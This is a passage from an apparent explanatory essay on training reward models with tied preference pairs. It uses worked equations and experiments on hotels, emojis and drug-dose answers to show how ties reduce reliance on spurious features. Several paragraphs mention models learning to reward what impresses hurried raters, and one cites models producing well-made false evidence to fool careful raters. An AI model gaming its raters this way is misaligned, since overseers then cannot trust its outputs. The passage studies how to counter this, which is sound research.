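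This result requires more than equal overall value. Two responses can tie in value because one is more accurate and the other is clearer. In that case, d has nonzero entries for accuracy and clarity, so training on the pair also affects their weights.

The earlier example with correctness and length shows what happens when ties and ordinary pairs are mixed. Winners led by 1 in correctness and by 0.8 in length, and DPO gave the two features weights of 0.8/β and 0.4/β. Suppose the developer adds one tie for every ordinary pair, and the average squared difference in length is 2 in the ties, as it is in the ordinary pairs. The equations for the weights become

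2c + l = 2/β

c + 4l = 1.6/β

Only the coefficient of l in the second equation has changed, from 2 to 4. The solution is about 0.91/β for correctness and 0.17/β for length. Before, two extra units of length made up for losing one unit of correctness, and now it takes more than five. The weight on correctness rises even though no tie acts on it directly, because correctness now accounts for choices that length used to account for. With nine ties for every ordinary pair, the weight on length falls to 0.03/β. Ties alone would not work, since they contain no information about whether correctness is good or bad.

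Moya and colleagues prove that ties reduce reliance on accompaniments in this way, assuming small margins and a further regularity condition. In the simplest case, where the accompaniments vary equally and independently, the share of the original weight that remains is at most

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s),

where α is the share of ordinary pairs in the data, and λ and s are the average squared differences in an accompaniment in ordinary pairs and in ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties and s is five times λ, at most 32% of the weight remains. A few ties with large contrasts can thus do as much as many with small ones.

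The experiments also tested conditions that the proof does not cover. When ties made up a quarter of the data, the neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations rose from about 25% to about 70%, and its accuracy on familiar data did not fall. The benefit appeared only in larger datasets. In small ones, ordinary estimation error still caused most of the mistakes.

In the hotel task, training on ties with high contrast in the irrelevant details raised accuracy to 87% when correlations were reversed, and from 74% to 83% when those details no longer correlated with quality. Accuracy on familiar data stayed at 92%. Low-contrast ties raised accuracy under reversed correlations only to 77%. Oddly, the model trained on high-contrast ties did better when the correlations were reversed than when they were absent. Any remaining reliance on the details would produce the opposite result, so the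 two test sets may differ in some other way.

### Choosing which ties to use

A model learns nothing from a tie if it already gives both responses the same reward. *Selective Tie Learning* therefore examines which ties are worth training on when a developer can use only some of them.

The researchers build the pool by taking the winner of an ordinary pair and changing only its incidental features. For hotels, they replace seven irrelevant details in the winner's profile, such as the building's age, with those of another hotel. In a second task, the safe response to a prompt always wins and usually contains more emojis than the other response. They make a tie by removing every emoji from the safe response.

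One selection method estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on accompaniments, taking into account how the rest of the training would respond. It correctly identifies some ties that would increase that reliance. In a simulation with a weighted-sum policy, it correctly predicted whether a tie would help or harm in 99.8% of cases. The other method needs less compute and just selects the ties with the largest reward gaps, in either direction. Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best use of the gaps on average if the differences in accompaniments follow a particular normal distribution.

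Both tests below reverse the usual correlation between the accompaniments and quality. The model is a small version of Llama trained with 500 ties:

| Task | Ties chosen at random | Ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

Selecting the ties with the largest gaps considerably reduces the number needed. The 300 hotel ties with the largest gaps did better than 750 random ones, and 500 emoji ties selected the same way also did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as more of the pool is used, because both methods then use nearly the same ties. Even with the selected emoji ties, the model was wrong almost a third of the time.

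Choosing the ties with the largest gaps has a risk that these tasks could not reveal. A large gap between two supposedly equal responses may mean that an accompaniment is influencing the model, or that the responses differ in quality and the model has detected it. If some ties are wrong, this method would tend to select pairs where a person missed a real difference in quality. The hotel ties avoided this problem because the researchers wrote the formula for a hotel's value and changed only details outside it. *Selective Tie Learning* assumes that a pool of ties exists and leaves open how to build a reliable one.

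### Who can certify a tie

Someone who builds a tie must know that two responses are equally good and be able to vary the accompanying features without changing the quality. The rater in the drug example lacked much the same abilities.

Suppose a lay rater cannot tell whether answer A or answer B gives the right dose, and so declares a tie. The reward model currently gives 0.8 for a correct dose and 0.4 for a confident tone, so it rightly scores A, which has the correct dose, 0.4 higher than B, which has only the confident tone. Training on the false tie shrinks that gap by lowering the weight on correctness and raising the weight on confidence, even though the method was supposed to lower the weight on confidence.

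Developers could easily collect ties by giving raters an "about equally good" button, but it would have to be separate from "can't tell". They should leave out comparisons marked "can't tell", as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did. An even split of votes is no safer as evidence of a tie, because under Xing's model of attention the options could still differ in a dangerous way that few raters noticed.

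Tie training needs judgements that are more accurate than the ordinary labels, but they need not be perfect. For example, raters' quick verdicts might correlate 0.8 with an answer's real quality, and slower, more careful verdicts 0.95. A developer labels the ordinary pairs with quick verdicts because they are cheap, and a model trained on them learns to favour whatever impresses a hurried reader. The developer then pays for careful verdicts on a smaller set of pairs, keeps the pairs that those verdicts rate equal but that look unequal at first glance, and picks their winners at random.

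These ties reduce the reward for features that fool only hurried readers, but they can't remove errors that careful readers also make. Suppose each verdict equals quality plus an error unrelated to quality, and the error in a quick verdict is the careful reader's error plus a second, independent one. The ratio of error variance to quality variance is then 0.56 for quick verdicts and 0.11 for careful ones, so ties could remove at most about four fifths of the error variance. The rest might include well-made false evidence of the kind that Wen and colleagues' models learned to produce. Careful raters may call two answers equal because such evidence exactly offsets a difference in quality. Labelling that pair by coin toss then teaches the model to trade quality for false evidence at that rate.

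Despite this limit, tie training could plausibly improve on quick verdicts alone. The experiments don't test this, because the researchers in both papers decided what counted as quality and knew which features did not. Ties address the model's divergence from what the ratings favour. They reduce the rater's divergence from the values the ratings are meant to express only to the extent that someone judges the ties better than raters judged the original pairs.

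When two answers clearly differ in quality, careful raters provide more information by choosing the better one than by looking for ties. When the answers are nearly equal, however, a small effect of tone may decide which one they prefer, whereas tone can't affect a coin toss. A developer could also ask experts for pairs in which the better answer is the shorter one. Such pairs reduce the weight on length faster than ties do, but someone must first identify length as the problem, and too many of these pairs would teach the model to avoid length.

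Ties can work on features that nobody has named, as long as some of the tied responses differ in those features. Moya and colleagues suggest editing an accompanying feature if it is known, varying suspected ones such as style and formatting if it is not, and otherwise borrowing responses from other prompts, as RRM does. Each step requires less knowledge of the accompanying features than the one before, but the last has the same loophole as CROME's off-topic ties.

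The other requirement, varying only the accompaniment, rules out some ties. The reader who valued a correct answer at 5 if detailed and 3 if terse, and a wrong answer at −2 if detailed and 0 if terse, would not call either pair a tie. A developer who labelled both pairs as ties would train the model to ignore detail, when the reader wants it in correct answers but not in wrong ones.

Among answers without padding, no two are equally complete but different in length. A developer can create such a pair by padding a complete answer and pairing it with the original. Labeling the original as the winner is more accurate than choosing a winner at random, because padding wastes the reader's time.

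A usable tie for the hedge in answer A would keep the dose and the condition about body weight in both versions, stated plainly in one and hesitantly in the other. Removing the condition from the plain version would sharpen the contrast in confidence, but the two answers would no longer be equally correct.
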